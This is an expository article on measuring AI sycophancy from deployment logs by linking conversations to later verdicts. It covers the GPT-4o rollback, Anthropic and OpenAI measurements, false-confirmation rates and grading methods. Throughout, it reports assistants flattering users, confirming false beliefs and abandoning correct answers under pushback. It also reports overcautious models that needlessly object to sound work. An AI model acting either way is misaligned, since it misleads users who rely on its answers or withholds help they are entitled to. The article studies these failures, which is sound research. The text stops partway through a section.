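# Measuring sycophancy from deployment logs when ground truth arrives only later

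## Sycophancy, conversation logs and truth that arrives late

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI assistant to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. For example, the assistant may repeat a user's wrong date, or apologize and give a worse answer when a user disputes a correct one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines it as affirming a user's stance "even when it conflicts with factual accuracy or sound judgment". Some researchers also use the word for flattery and emotional support. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) notes that measuring sycophancy requires knowing whether each claim was true, because endorsing a correct claim is helpful.

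It is easy to check whether an assistant has agreed with a false belief about the capital of Australia, but much of what people tell an assistant can't be checked at the time. They say that a symptom is harmless, that a share price will recover or that a colleague caused a failure. The truth often comes out weeks or months later, when the company that runs the assistant may still have the conversation. In principle, someone could then compare the conversations with the facts and count how often the assistant had agreed with a false belief.

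### Why assistants learn to agree

Developers train assistants partly on human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and further training makes the assistant more likely to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If people even slightly prefer replies that agree with them, the reward model learns that preference and the training amplifies it.

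Shapira and colleagues worked out what the enlargement depends on. Under light training pressure, the rise in agreement with a user's false belief is roughly

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

where β is the strength of the pressure and p is the share of replies that agreed before this training began. The middle term is 0.25 for a model that agreed half the time and about 0.02 for one that agreed 2% of the time, so a model that was already sure of the right answer hardly moves. A claim that nobody can check yet is one on which a model has little reason to be sure. If the reward gap is the same, approval training should do more damage there than on textbook facts.

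Researchers still disagree about how strongly people prefer agreeable replies. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of replies and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. People also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature shifted the chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later compared three sets of human preferences. In the set with the strongest preference for agreement, people chose the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In the set with the weakest, the difference was 1.5 percentage points. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

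Some sycophancy appears before a model is trained on human feedback. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from the base model (which has only learned to predict text) to the finished product. Every base model shifted towards a claim placed in the question. Dropping a correct answer because the user objects was largely absent from the base models but appeared in every version with later training.

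### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users by the company's count. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's system prompt to reduce these effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

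The update added a new reward signal to training, based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts gives that signal's numerical weight. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the longer one, its early assessment is that several changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

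Before launch, OpenAI tried the model on a small share of real users, who seemed to like it. Results on its standard test sets also looked good, though none of the tests that governed deployment tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched it.

Suppose a user is certain that a job interview went well and that an offer will follow. The assistant agrees and helps draft a resignation letter, the user clicks thumbs-up that evening, and the rejection comes nine days later. This is a false confirmation, meaning that the assistant endorsed or built on a belief that the user had stated and that later proved false. The click could not have revealed this because the only evidence about the offer at the time was the user's own belief. The user would have clicked thumbs-up in the same way if the offer had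 later come, so more clicks like this can't distinguish the two cases, and a developer who trains on them rewards both equally.

Users do not always reward flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people talked through decisions with a chatbot, and those who got a deliberately more sycophantic version found it less useful and less enjoyable. But they were rating the conversation, and a calm, unflattering reply can confirm a false belief just as well. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A later rating helps only if the user has learned the truth by then and connects it with what the assistant said.

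### What a log holds

A deployment log is the stored record of conversations between an assistant and its actual users. Most are private, but a few public ones give an idea of what they contain. The best known is *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which offered free access to ChatGPT models to people who agreed to have their chats published. Its first full release has about a million conversations. Each includes the messages, the time, the model version, the user's country and state, some browser details and a hashed IP address (a scrambled code that stands in for the user's internet address).

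LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public set of a million chats, records less. It has the text and the name of the model but no times or user identifiers, according to a comparison of the two sets in *RAW* (2026). Without times, the set is almost unusable for claims that can only be checked later. If a user writes that prices will fall next month, and the chat could have taken place at any point between April and August 2023, a researcher can't tell which month's prices to check. The model version also matters, because the provider may have replaced the model by the time the truth is known, and a sycophancy rate that mixes several versions doesn't describe any one of them.

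Ratings are patchy. ChatGPT collects thumbs, as the April episode made plain, whereas WildChat's users rated nothing, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026).

Some users surely come back and report how things turned out, but only about 41% of the WildChat conversations that Zhao and colleagues published go beyond a single exchange. In the rest, the user never writes again after the first reply. Following a person from one conversation to the next is also hard. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used hashed addresses to do this on a later and larger release of WildChat, after removing addresses that several people probably shared. It kept 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, an average of fewer than 1.4 each, and presents its user-level results with caution.

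A log doesn't show what the user did after the conversation or whether the user's belief was true. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) describes 67 cases in which people sought advice on something to buy. The records contained no transactions and no later messages in which a user reported one. Without some assumption about which users report back, the data are equally consistent with a purchase in none of the 67 cases and in all of them. Similarly, a log in which no user returns to complain that the assistant confirmed a false belief is compatible with any number of such confirmations.

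### Three ways to measure sycophancy

Most published measurements of sycophancy use questions whose answers the researcher already knows. Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants quiz questions with and without a hint from the user, such as tentatively suggesting a wrong answer. The hint cut accuracy by up to 27%. When they challenged answers with "Are you sure?", one early model, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) uses the same approach with questions drawn from online searches. Each model answers yes, no or uncertain, and the researchers count how often a correct or uncertain answer becomes wrong after the user states a false belief.

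In such a test, only the user's belief differs between the two versions of the question, so that belief must have caused any change in the answer. Flip rates still need careful interpretation, however. Yao and colleagues point out that an answer flips only when the influence of the user's claim exceeds the initial lead of the model's own answer. A model that flips less often may therefore give the user's claim just as much weight, but its own answers may have started with larger leads.

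Tests of this kind can't measure the rate of sycophancy in real use, because the researcher picks the questions. They also lack context that deployed assistants often have, such as a profile of the user or earlier chats. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models. And the tests can't cover beliefs that are still unresolved when the user states them, because the test writer needs to know the correct answers in advance.

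Having a person or a language model mark the sycophantic replies in real conversations solves the problem of realism. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results from this method and from a test on a fixed set of messages. On the fixed set, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the new main model, a drop of 64%. On live traffic, the share of sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. The similar drops suggest that the trend is real, but they don't show how many replies, sycophantic or not, endorsed something false.

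Often the transcript isn't enough to settle that. In the chat logs behind *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages; one told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions. A reader can see that this is exaggerated but can't necessarily tell whether the idea was any good, and has little to go on when the claims are less extravagant. A grader has roughly the information the assistant had at the time, so it will tend to pass a sober reply that accepts a wrong diagnosis and mark down a gushing one that accepts a right diagnosis. Anthropic graded a large sample of chats with its assistant Claude for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), and lists as one limitation that transcripts do not show how people acted afterwards.

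The remaining method, and the one covered here, is outcome linkage, which joins each conversation to a record of what happened later, often held by someone else. Researchers have begun to do this, but so far for other purposes. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) coded all 17,930 turns of the conversations that 185 people had with a career-reflection chatbot and tied them to later surveys. The developers had told the chatbot not to validate everything automatically. In the larger of the two studies, it praised or reassured the user in 51.7% of its turns and challenged them in 1.2%, but the researchers found no link between the praise and any outcome. However, the outcomes were survey scores, such as doubt about one's career, and nobody checked whether the plans the chatbot praised were sound.

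Conlon and Schwardmann linked chat transcripts to users' decisions. Their ordinary chatbot raised 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, yet people who started with opposite leanings ended up closer together than similar people who had no chat. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved a little. A sycophantic transcript therefore does not prove that the user made a worse decision, which is a good reason to check outcomes. But this was an experiment with tasks supplied by the researchers.

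*Directional AI Advice* (2026), a healthcare experiment that pairs chatbot logs with hospital records, comes closest to a medical version. Patients with access to the chatbot received fewer prescriptions and more diagnostic tests. The records also show who returned to the same hospital within two weeks, but the paper rightly does not treat fewer return visits as evidence of better health, since a patient who stays away may have recovered or gone elsewhere. To count false confirmations, one would need to know from the hospital records whether patients had the condition they named to the chatbot.

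Outcome linkage would then give a rate of false confirmation for beliefs that real people held, which the other methods cannot provide. It would not explain why the assistant confirmed a false belief. The assistant may have made the same mistake unprompted, so linkage alone cannot distinguish deference from ignorance. It also covers only beliefs that are later found to be true or false.

### Where late verdicts come from

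Forecasts are the clearest case. For example, a user writes on 3 March that the central bank will cut interest rates that month, and the assistant plans a mortgage around the cut. The bank publicly announces its decision on the 19th, which shows whether the user and everyone else who expected a cut that month were right.

A diagnosis is harder to check. Suppose someone with a sore calf is sure it's a pulled muscle, the assistant suggests stretches, and eight days later an ultrasound shows a blood clot. The result is in a hospital file that the assistant's provider ordinarily can't see, and it exists only because the patient went for a scan.

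At work, a review may determine whether the user was right. For example, an engineer tells the assistant during an outage that the latest software release is to blame, and they spend an hour rolling it back. Two weeks later, a review traces the failure to an expired certificate. The reviewers knew how the outage had ended, which the engineer did not know during the conversation.

News claims may be checked by people who have no connection to the conversation. For example, a user repeats a post saying that the town's water is contaminated and asks which filter to buy. The assistant recommends one, and the following week fact-checkers find that the post was false. They checked it because it had spread widely. The assistant could have given the same reply about a rumour that reached only forty people, and probably nobody would ever have checked it.

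## What exactly is being estimated

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, surveyed 106 experts. About 94% called sycophancy a significant problem in current systems, but when they rated 24 specific behaviours, one expert's scores poorly predicted another's. Counting sycophancy in logs therefore requires narrower definitions, so that two people who read the same transcript will mostly count the same things.

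### Beliefs, confirmations and verdicts

A stated belief is a claim the user presents as true or likely and that someone could later check. The user doesn't have to write "I think". Someone who asks how to stretch a pulled muscle has stated that the muscle is pulled, and someone who seriously doubts that the bank will cut rates has stated that it won't. "My brother says it's a clot" reports the brother's belief, not the user's. A belief with a number attached, such as a 70% chance of a cut, needs separate treatment because one outcome can't show it to be false.

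A confirmation is a reply that endorses the stated belief, either openly or by building on it without objection. Repeating the belief back to the user isn't enough. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, gave ten open models statements of the form "I believe that X" and asked whether the user believed X. The right answer was always yes, even when X was false. With ordinary belief verbs, the models got 48.3% of the cases with a false X right, largely because they judged whether X was true instead of whether the user believed it. When told not to fact-check, they got 80.7% right. Someone labelling transcripts could make the reverse mistake and read "you suspect the new release" as agreement that the release caused the outage.

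A verdict is the later finding, by anyone, that the belief was true or false. It concerns the belief and not the user's reasoning, so a belief that was reasonable at the time can still be found false.

A false confirmation alone doesn't prove sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions: a cue from the user, a shift towards that cue, and a resulting loss of epistemic integrity. Joining a log to a later verdict can't show whether the response shifted towards the cue.

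### Three rates from one table

Take an invented example of 10,000 conversations. Each comes from a different user and contains one stated belief, and every verdict has arrived.

| Invented example | Belief true | Belief false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant confirmed | 6,300 | 1,200 | 7,500 |
| Assistant did not confirm | 700 | 1,800 | 2,500 |
| Total | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |

There are 1,200 false confirmations, and dividing them by three different totals gives three rates that are easy to confuse.

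The assistant confirmed 1,200 of the 3,000 false beliefs, so its false-confirmation rate is 40%. This rate measures how often the assistant agrees with users who are wrong, and it is the natural figure for comparing two versions of a model.

In the invented example, the assistant confirmed 7,500 beliefs, of which 1,200 were false, so the false share of confirmations is 16%. This is the figure that matters to a user deciding how far to trust a confirmation. Before the assistant replies, a belief has a 70% chance of being true. That chance rises to 84% if the assistant confirms the belief and falls to 28% if it doesn't.

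False confirmations also make up 1,200 of all 10,000 conversations, or 12%. At that rate, a service handling a million such conversations a day would produce 120,000 false confirmations daily. The rate is only a rough guide to harm, since it counts a wrong film release date the same as a missed blood clot. Bhattacharjee and colleagues label each user claim for its stakes as well as its validity, and a study of logs could use similar labels to report the serious cases separately.

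Simple arithmetic connects the three:

share of all conversations = false-confirmation rate × share of beliefs that are false = 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12

false share of confirmations = share of all conversations ÷ share of beliefs confirmed = 0.12 ÷ 0.75 = 0.16

So two of the rates depend on how often users are wrong, even if the assistant's behaviour stays the same. Suppose half the beliefs in the invented example were false and the assistant still confirmed 90% of true beliefs and 40% of false ones. The false share of confirmations would rise to about 31%, and false confirmations would make up 20% of conversations. If only one belief in ten were false, these two rates would be about 5% and 4%.

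*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum's top comment blamed the poster, the eight models tested cleared the poster 42% of the time, with individual models ranging from 18% to 65%. This figure is similar to the false-confirmation rate, with the top comment serving as ground truth. But the researchers deliberately chose 2,000 posts that drew blame and 2,000 that didn't, so the share of "not your fault" answers that were wrong in this set is a poor guide to the share that would be wrong in ordinary use.

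### Why true beliefs have to be reported too

Any report of the false-confirmation rate should also give the share of true beliefs confirmed, which is 90% in the invented example. An assistant could get a false-confirmation rate of 0% by contradicting everyone, including the 7,000 people in the example who were right, or by answering every message with "I can't say".

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, makes the same argument with signal detection theory. A test that scores only the errors caught rewards suspicion. The theory separates how well a checker can tell true from false (written d′) from how readily the checker objects. Applied to an assistant,

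d′ = z(share of false beliefs not confirmed) − z(share of true beliefs not confirmed)

where z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. For the invented example this is z(0.60) − z(0.10), or about 1.53.

Suppose the developer makes this assistant more reluctant to agree but no better at telling true from false. With d′ unchanged, the false-confirmation rate could fall from 40% to 20%. The false share of confirmations would fall to about 10%, and false confirmations would make up 6% of conversations. All three rates would look much better, but the share of true beliefs confirmed would drop from 90% to about 76%, so roughly 1,000 more people who were right would not have their beliefs confirmed.

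That might still be a good tradeoff. If there are seven true beliefs for every three false ones and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the assistant should object only when the evidence is at least 7/3 times as likely if the belief is false as if it is true. If letting a false belief through is ten times as bad as a needless objection, the threshold falls to about 0.23, and the assistant should object even when the evidence somewhat supports the user's belief. The threshold should therefore be lower for a belief about a sore calf than for one about a film's release date, because missing a medical error can do more harm.

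Objecting too much is a failure that occurs in practice. Furtmann and Gerard (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, had models review excerpts from research methods and found almost no false reassurance. Instead, the models mostly recommended revising sound excerpts. Sinha (2026), in *SycoBench-600*, tested whether seven assistants accept correct suggestions and resist wrong ones, and found that a model that is willing to update doesn't necessarily update selectively.

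A headline sycophancy rate can count improvements as failures. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged models' answers to mathematical and medical questions and called a change sycophantic whether it went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Its overall rate was near 58%, according to a summary in *PARROT* (2025), and most of the changes were from wrong to right. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on 400 questions with a newer model. At the strongest level of challenge, the original method flagged 93 changes, of which 46 went from wrong to right. In a table like the one above, those 46 would be confirmations of true beliefs.

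### Hard examples

A hedged reply should count as a confirmation if deleting the hedge would leave the advice unchanged. Suppose the assistant tells the user with the sore calf that it sounds like a pulled muscle, though a doctor could take a look if it gets worse. That reply should count, because the hedge doesn't change what the user will do next. A reply that a pulled muscle is possible, but that a clot can feel the same and needs checking today, should not count. Pulipaka and colleagues use a similar test to grade severity, in which their judge finds the strongest sentence in the user's favour and checks whether deleting it would change the recommendation or the takeaway.

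Yes/no labels handle borderline replies badly. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, scored 8,830 replies both on a five-point severity scale and with a yes/no verdict. The scoring guide calls level 3 "substantive sycophancy", but only 6.3% of the 1,760 replies at that level were judged sycophantic in the yes/no verdict, against 95.9% at levels 4 and 5. One remedy is a separate label for uncertain replies. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* reports moves from a correct answer to "uncertain" alongside moves to agreement, but doesn't count them as agreement. If 300 of the 1,800 unconfirmed false beliefs in the invented example had drawn a borderline reply, the false-confirmation rate would be 40% if those replies didn't count as confirmations and 50% if they did. Publishing both rates is better than publishing one, because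 readers can then see the effect of that choice.

The user who asked which filter to buy for the town's contaminated water got a recommendation and no comment on the rumour. This counts as a confirmation because the recommendation builds on the belief. If the user had mentioned the water and then asked for help with a birthday message, the reply wouldn't count because it wouldn't have built on the rumour. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 covered open agreement with a checkable error and only 11 covered carrying on without correcting one. The experts in their survey rated open and implicit ways of favouring a user's position as about equally sycophantic.

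Excluding replies that take no side can also distort a rate. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that advice without pushback can affirm the user, but they count only explicit affirmation, to be conservative. They also drop replies that neither affirm nor reject from the denominator. On general advice questions, the median model's rate was calculated from 885 of 3,027 questions. In the invented example, if 1,000 of the unconfirmed false beliefs had drawn replies that took no side, dropping them would raise the false-confirmation rate from 40% to 60%.

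Helping with a plan counts as a confirmation when the plan makes sense only if the user's belief is true. Drafting a resignation letter for someone who is sure of a job offer is one example. It doesn't count if the assistant first says clearly that the user should wait for the offer in writing, even if it then drafts the letter. Pulipaka and colleagues are stricter. They would fail a model that drafts a demand for a colleague's dismissal over one missed deadline, even if the model admits that nobody has shown the delay to be deliberate. They judge whether the action is justified, whereas a false-confirmation count measures only what the assistant endorsed. They also fail a reply that calls a draft good and buries the main objection among minor edits. A false-confirmation count should treat buried objections the same way, because an objection the user is unlikely to notice shouldn't cancel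 a confirmation.

Some assistants confirm a false belief and correct it ten turns later. Pulipaka and colleagues score a conversation by its worst turn, so later hedges do not improve the score. This makes sense for logs too, because the user may have acted or left before the correction. But a full correction an hour later is still better than none, so a study can record both whether the assistant ever confirmed the belief and its final position.

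The assistant often holds firm at first and then gives way. In Pulipaka and colleagues' simulated conversations, 94% of the sycophantic failures their judge cited came after the first reply. The simulated users were designed to keep pressing, so the figure will be lower in ordinary chats, but grading only first replies will miss these cases. A change of position isn't a failure if the user produces good evidence and the verdict is "true". It then counts as confirming a true belief.

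"Is the town's water contaminated?" states no belief, so a wrong yes is an error but not a false confirmation. "The water's contaminated, isn't it?" does state one. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) put the same 40 debatable claims to three models as questions and as statements of varying certainty. Sycophancy scores were close to zero for the questions and 24 percentage points higher for the statements, and they rose further when the user claimed to believe the point or to be convinced of it. The claims had no clear answers and the scores included flattery, so this isn't a difference in false confirmations, but it is a good reason to keep neutral questions out of the denominator. Adding 2,000 neutral questions about false claims to the invented example, with 200 wrong yeses, would lower the apparent false-confirmation rate from 40% to 28% even though the assistant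 treats stated beliefs exactly as before.

### Turns, conversations or users

Whether one counts conversations, beliefs or users makes no difference in the invented example, but it does in a real log. For example, a log might contain ten conversations about false beliefs. In nine, the assistant objects once and the user moves on. In the tenth, the user brings up the belief ten times and the assistant agrees each time. The false-confirmation rate is 10 out of 19 (53%) when counted by turns, but 1 out of 10 (10%) when counted by conversations.

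Counting turns gives the most weight to people who repeat themselves, and their extra turns add little information because they aren't independent. Fanous and colleagues found that sycophantic behaviour persisted 78.5% of the time. The best default is to count each stated belief once per conversation, so a conversation with three beliefs contributes three entries. This also fits the verdict, which applies to a belief rather than a turn.

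Longer conversations give the assistant more chances to yield, so this count isn't neutral either. Ye and colleagues cite data from Anthropic in which Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. A model whose users push back more often could look more sycophantic than another model for that reason alone.

Counting users shows how many people are affected. If 12% of conversations contain a false confirmation, as in the invented example, a person who has ten conversations has about a 72% chance of receiving at least one false confirmation, assuming the conversations are independent. They probably aren't, because the same person tends to bring the same kinds of belief. Many logs also can't reliably show which conversations belong to one person. Different users' conversations can also depend on the same outcome. If 2,000 people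 expect the same interest-rate cut, the assistant may have misled 2,000 people, but a margin of error that treats this one outcome as 2,000 separate findings will be far too narrow.

### Praise and moral support

These definitions leave out much of what people mean by sycophancy. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) define social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. Their benchmark measures whether a model validates the user's feelings, gives vague suggestions instead of clear guidance, accepts the user's framing of a problem, or takes the user's side in a moral conflict whichever side the user is on.

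On general advice questions, the 11 models tested validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for human advisers. They avoided direct guidance in 84% of replies (humans 21%) and accepted the user's framing in 88% (humans 60%). Each behaviour's score is the gap between the model and human rates, because there is no correct amount of comfort to compare with. The score therefore depends on which baseline the researchers choose. For a set of statements without human replies, they assumed that accepting the framing half the time was acceptable, and they also give results for a baseline of zero.

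Later outcomes don't help measure most sycophancy. If an assistant calls someone a brilliant founder and the company fails 18 months later, the failure doesn't show that the praise was false, since good founders fail too. But a forecast such as "You'll be profitable by next December" can be checked once the date arrives. When a reply contains both praise and a forecast, a log study can count the forecast and report the praise separately, if at all.

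For moral conflicts, ELEPHANT measures sycophancy without needing a verdict on who was at fault. It used 1,591 posts whose writers Reddit users had judged not to be in the wrong, and had a language model retell each from the other party's side. On average, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48% of pairs, ranging from 15% for the Claude and Gemini models to 68% for a small Llama model. If only one party was at fault, at least one of the two replies in each of these pairs must have been wrong, which can be established without waiting for ground truth.

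Social sycophancy and false confirmation don't necessarily go together. Gemini was the least sycophantic model in ELEPHANT and the most sycophantic in SycEval. Warmth is also a poor sign of error. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote 50 pairs of equally warm replies. In each pair, one reply reached the conclusion the facts supported and the other only flattered the user. ELEPHANT's validation measure flagged 100% of the sound replies and 96% of the flattering ones. Its framing measure did better, flagging 10% and 88%.

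Occasionally a user states a belief but hopes to hear the opposite. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user writes, "I think I did something wrong", and the model replies that the user did nothing wrong. The model flatters the user by rejecting the stated belief, so a count of false confirmations would not include this reply.

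## Finding beliefs and confirmations in transcripts

A million conversations are too many for people to read, so a language model does most of the labelling and people check a sample. The work has four steps: selecting conversations that contain a checkable belief, recording each belief as a dated proposition, grading the reply, and only then looking up whether the belief turned out to be true.

### From a conversation to a dated proposition

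Selection should depend only on what the user wrote. If the model that selects conversations is also given the assistant's reply, it may detect a user's belief more easily when the assistant disputed it, and the sample will contain too many objections. The sample must also exclude role-play, fiction and automated traffic. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* leaves WildChat conversations from September 2024 onwards out of its main analysis because the later data contain huge spikes of activity that doesn't look like people chatting.

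A cheap model usually makes the first pass, and it misses some cases. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Their first-pass model kept 110,233 of them, or 7.35%. In a trial on 5,000 other conversations, they also ran the full grader on the ones the first-pass model rejected, and found that it had discarded about 12% of the conversations the full grader rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Any log study should run its full grader on a sample of rejected conversations.

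The next step is to rewrite the user's words as a claim that a later record can confirm or refute. "Rates are coming down this month", written on 3 March, might become "The central bank will announce a cut in its main interest rate between 3 and 31 March". The entry should also include the date, the user's exact words and a note of what would make the claim false.

Labellers have to write the proposition before they learn the outcome, because the wording can determine whether it counts as true. A user with a sore calf may have both a pulled muscle and a blood clot. In that case, "The user has a pulled muscle" is true, but "The pain has no serious cause" is false. A labeller who has already seen the scan could pick either wording without noticing that they had made a choice.

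### Grading the reply before opening the verdict

The grader only has to decide whether the reply confirms the proposition. That doesn't require an opinion on whether the proposition is true.

Sycophancy graders often judge agreement and accuracy together. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) includes a grading prompt that calls for a single-word label covering "AI sycophancy and objective accuracy". Agreement "without objective basis" counts as sycophantic, while mainstream expert advice does not. When the ground truth arrives later, that label doesn't show whether the assistant had agreed with the user.

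Agreement can be graded separately from flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann had a model judge what share of the considerations in a chat supported the user's initial leaning, and rate flattery on a scale from 1 to 9. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) had models rate 838 conversations on eight items without telling them that the speaker was an AI. A log study could likewise hide the assistant's name and version, in case knowing them would bias the grader toward newer models.

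The conversations used to test a grader should include some in which the user is right. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote test conversations like this, in which the user wants agreement on a factual point and is correct. Their benchmark shouldn't penalize that agreement, but a count of confirmations has to include it. A grader that recognizes agreement only when it looks misguided will undercount how often the assistant confirms true beliefs.

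The grader must not know the outcome, because hindsight changes how a borderline reply reads. "Probably muscular, but see a doctor if it gets worse" looks sensible if the pain came from a pulled muscle, but careless if a scan found a clot. A grader who knew the outcomes might mark every borderline reply to a false belief as a confirmation, but not equally borderline replies to true beliefs. A larger sample wouldn't remove this bias, because the errors would all be in the same direction.

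Graders can learn the outcome even if the verdict file is hidden from them. The user may return to the same chat and report the scan result, so the grader's copy should stop before any such message. A person who labels March conversations in June probably remembers what the central bank did, and a language model trained after the event may have learned it from the news. Sharma, McCain and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to grade chats going back to late 2024, a year or so before that model's release, and told it to judge delusional claims by "current scientific/expert consensus". Grading this way does little harm with claims about secret persecution, which look much the same a year later, but it could reveal the outcome of a forecast made in late 2024 about the following spring.

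The safest grader is a model whose training data end before the outcome. If that model is too weak, researchers can test a newer one for leaks by asking it how each event turned out, without showing it the transcript. They can also replace real names in a transcript, such as a bank's, with fictional ones and check whether the labels change. Leaks are mainly a risk for forecasts and news, since one patient's scan is unlikely to be in any training data.

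Once the labels are final, someone joins them to the verdicts. If a proposition then proves too vague to settle, it should be recorded as unresolved, because rewording it at that point would let knowledge of the outcome influence the wording.

### Anthropic's guidance study

In April 2026, Anthropic published a count of sycophancy in real requests for advice. The researchers sampled 1 million claude.ai conversations from March and April and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier identified 37,657 of these, about 6%, as conversations in which people asked what they personally should do, such as whether to take a job. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of them, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

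Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. By that standard, 9% of the guidance conversations contained sycophancy, compared with 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships had the largest number of cases, roughly a third of the total when calculated from the published percentages.

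Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in the other domains. Ye and colleagues cite this study's finding that sycophancy doubled under pushback, from 9% to 18%. Anthropic attributes the increase to Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic, which it says makes it hard for Claude to stay neutral under pressure, especially after hearing only one side. But part of the increase may come from the grading, since Claude can only fail to hold its position when a user challenges it. People may also push back most on the subjects where Claude would have been sycophantic anyway.

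The grader's standard doesn't depend on whether the user was right. If Claude hears only one side and declares that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them, the grader counts that as a failure even if the partner later admits it. So the 9% isn't an estimate of any of the three rates in the invented table. A linked study might also rank the domains differently, because many spiritual beliefs will never be confirmed or refuted.

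Anthropic used the findings to train the newer models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, then stress-tested them on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations through the feedback button. The new model received part of each conversation as if it had written the earlier replies itself, which makes it harder to change course. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and both new models improved across all guidance domains.

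Anthropic chose these conversations because they contained past failures, so the test compares models under pressure and doesn't estimate how often they fail in ordinary use. The test is a form of replay that keeps the user's belief in place, so it can't show whether the belief caused the agreement. Anthropic also says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

The transcripts don't show what people did with the guidance. In 22% of conversations, users mentioned other sources of support, such as family or a professional, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had changed anyone's mind. Anthropic proposes interviewing people afterwards. If the interviewers also asked whether the user's belief had turned out to be true, the answers would provide some of the missing ground truth.

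### OpenAI's measurements for GPT-5

OpenAI reported that sycophantic replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users with GPT-5's main model, compared with the most recent GPT-4o. The figures, which OpenAI calls preliminary, come from a random sample of replies in early A/B tests, which give different users different models over the same period. OpenAI gives no absolute rates. A 69% fall could be from 10% to 3.1%, which removes about 69 sycophantic replies per thousand, or from 1% to 0.31%, which removes about 7.

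OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward while training GPT-5. If it used the same grader to measure live traffic, some of the fall in measured sycophancy could come from replies that score better without being less sycophantic. OpenAI doesn't say in the system card whether the grader was the same.

The card also reports a factuality check in which a grader with web access looked for errors in replies to prompts representative of real ChatGPT use. According to OpenAI's chart, 9.6% of the main model's factual claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o, and 11.6% of its replies contained at least one major error, compared with 20.6% for GPT-4o. For the slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%, compared with 12.7% and 22.0% for its predecessor, o3.

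This check tests the truth of the assistant's claims but not of the user's beliefs. If a user wrongly thinks the town's water is contaminated and asks for a filter, every claim in the assistant's recommendation may be correct. The check is also limited to evidence available on the web on the day of grading. OpenAI reported sycophancy and factual error as separate totals. Scoring both on the same replies would have come closer to counting false confirmations.

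### Users who report back in the same chat

Some users describe what happened next before the chat ends. Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched for such messages in their sample of chats from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they used a tool that shows researchers summaries instead of raw chats.

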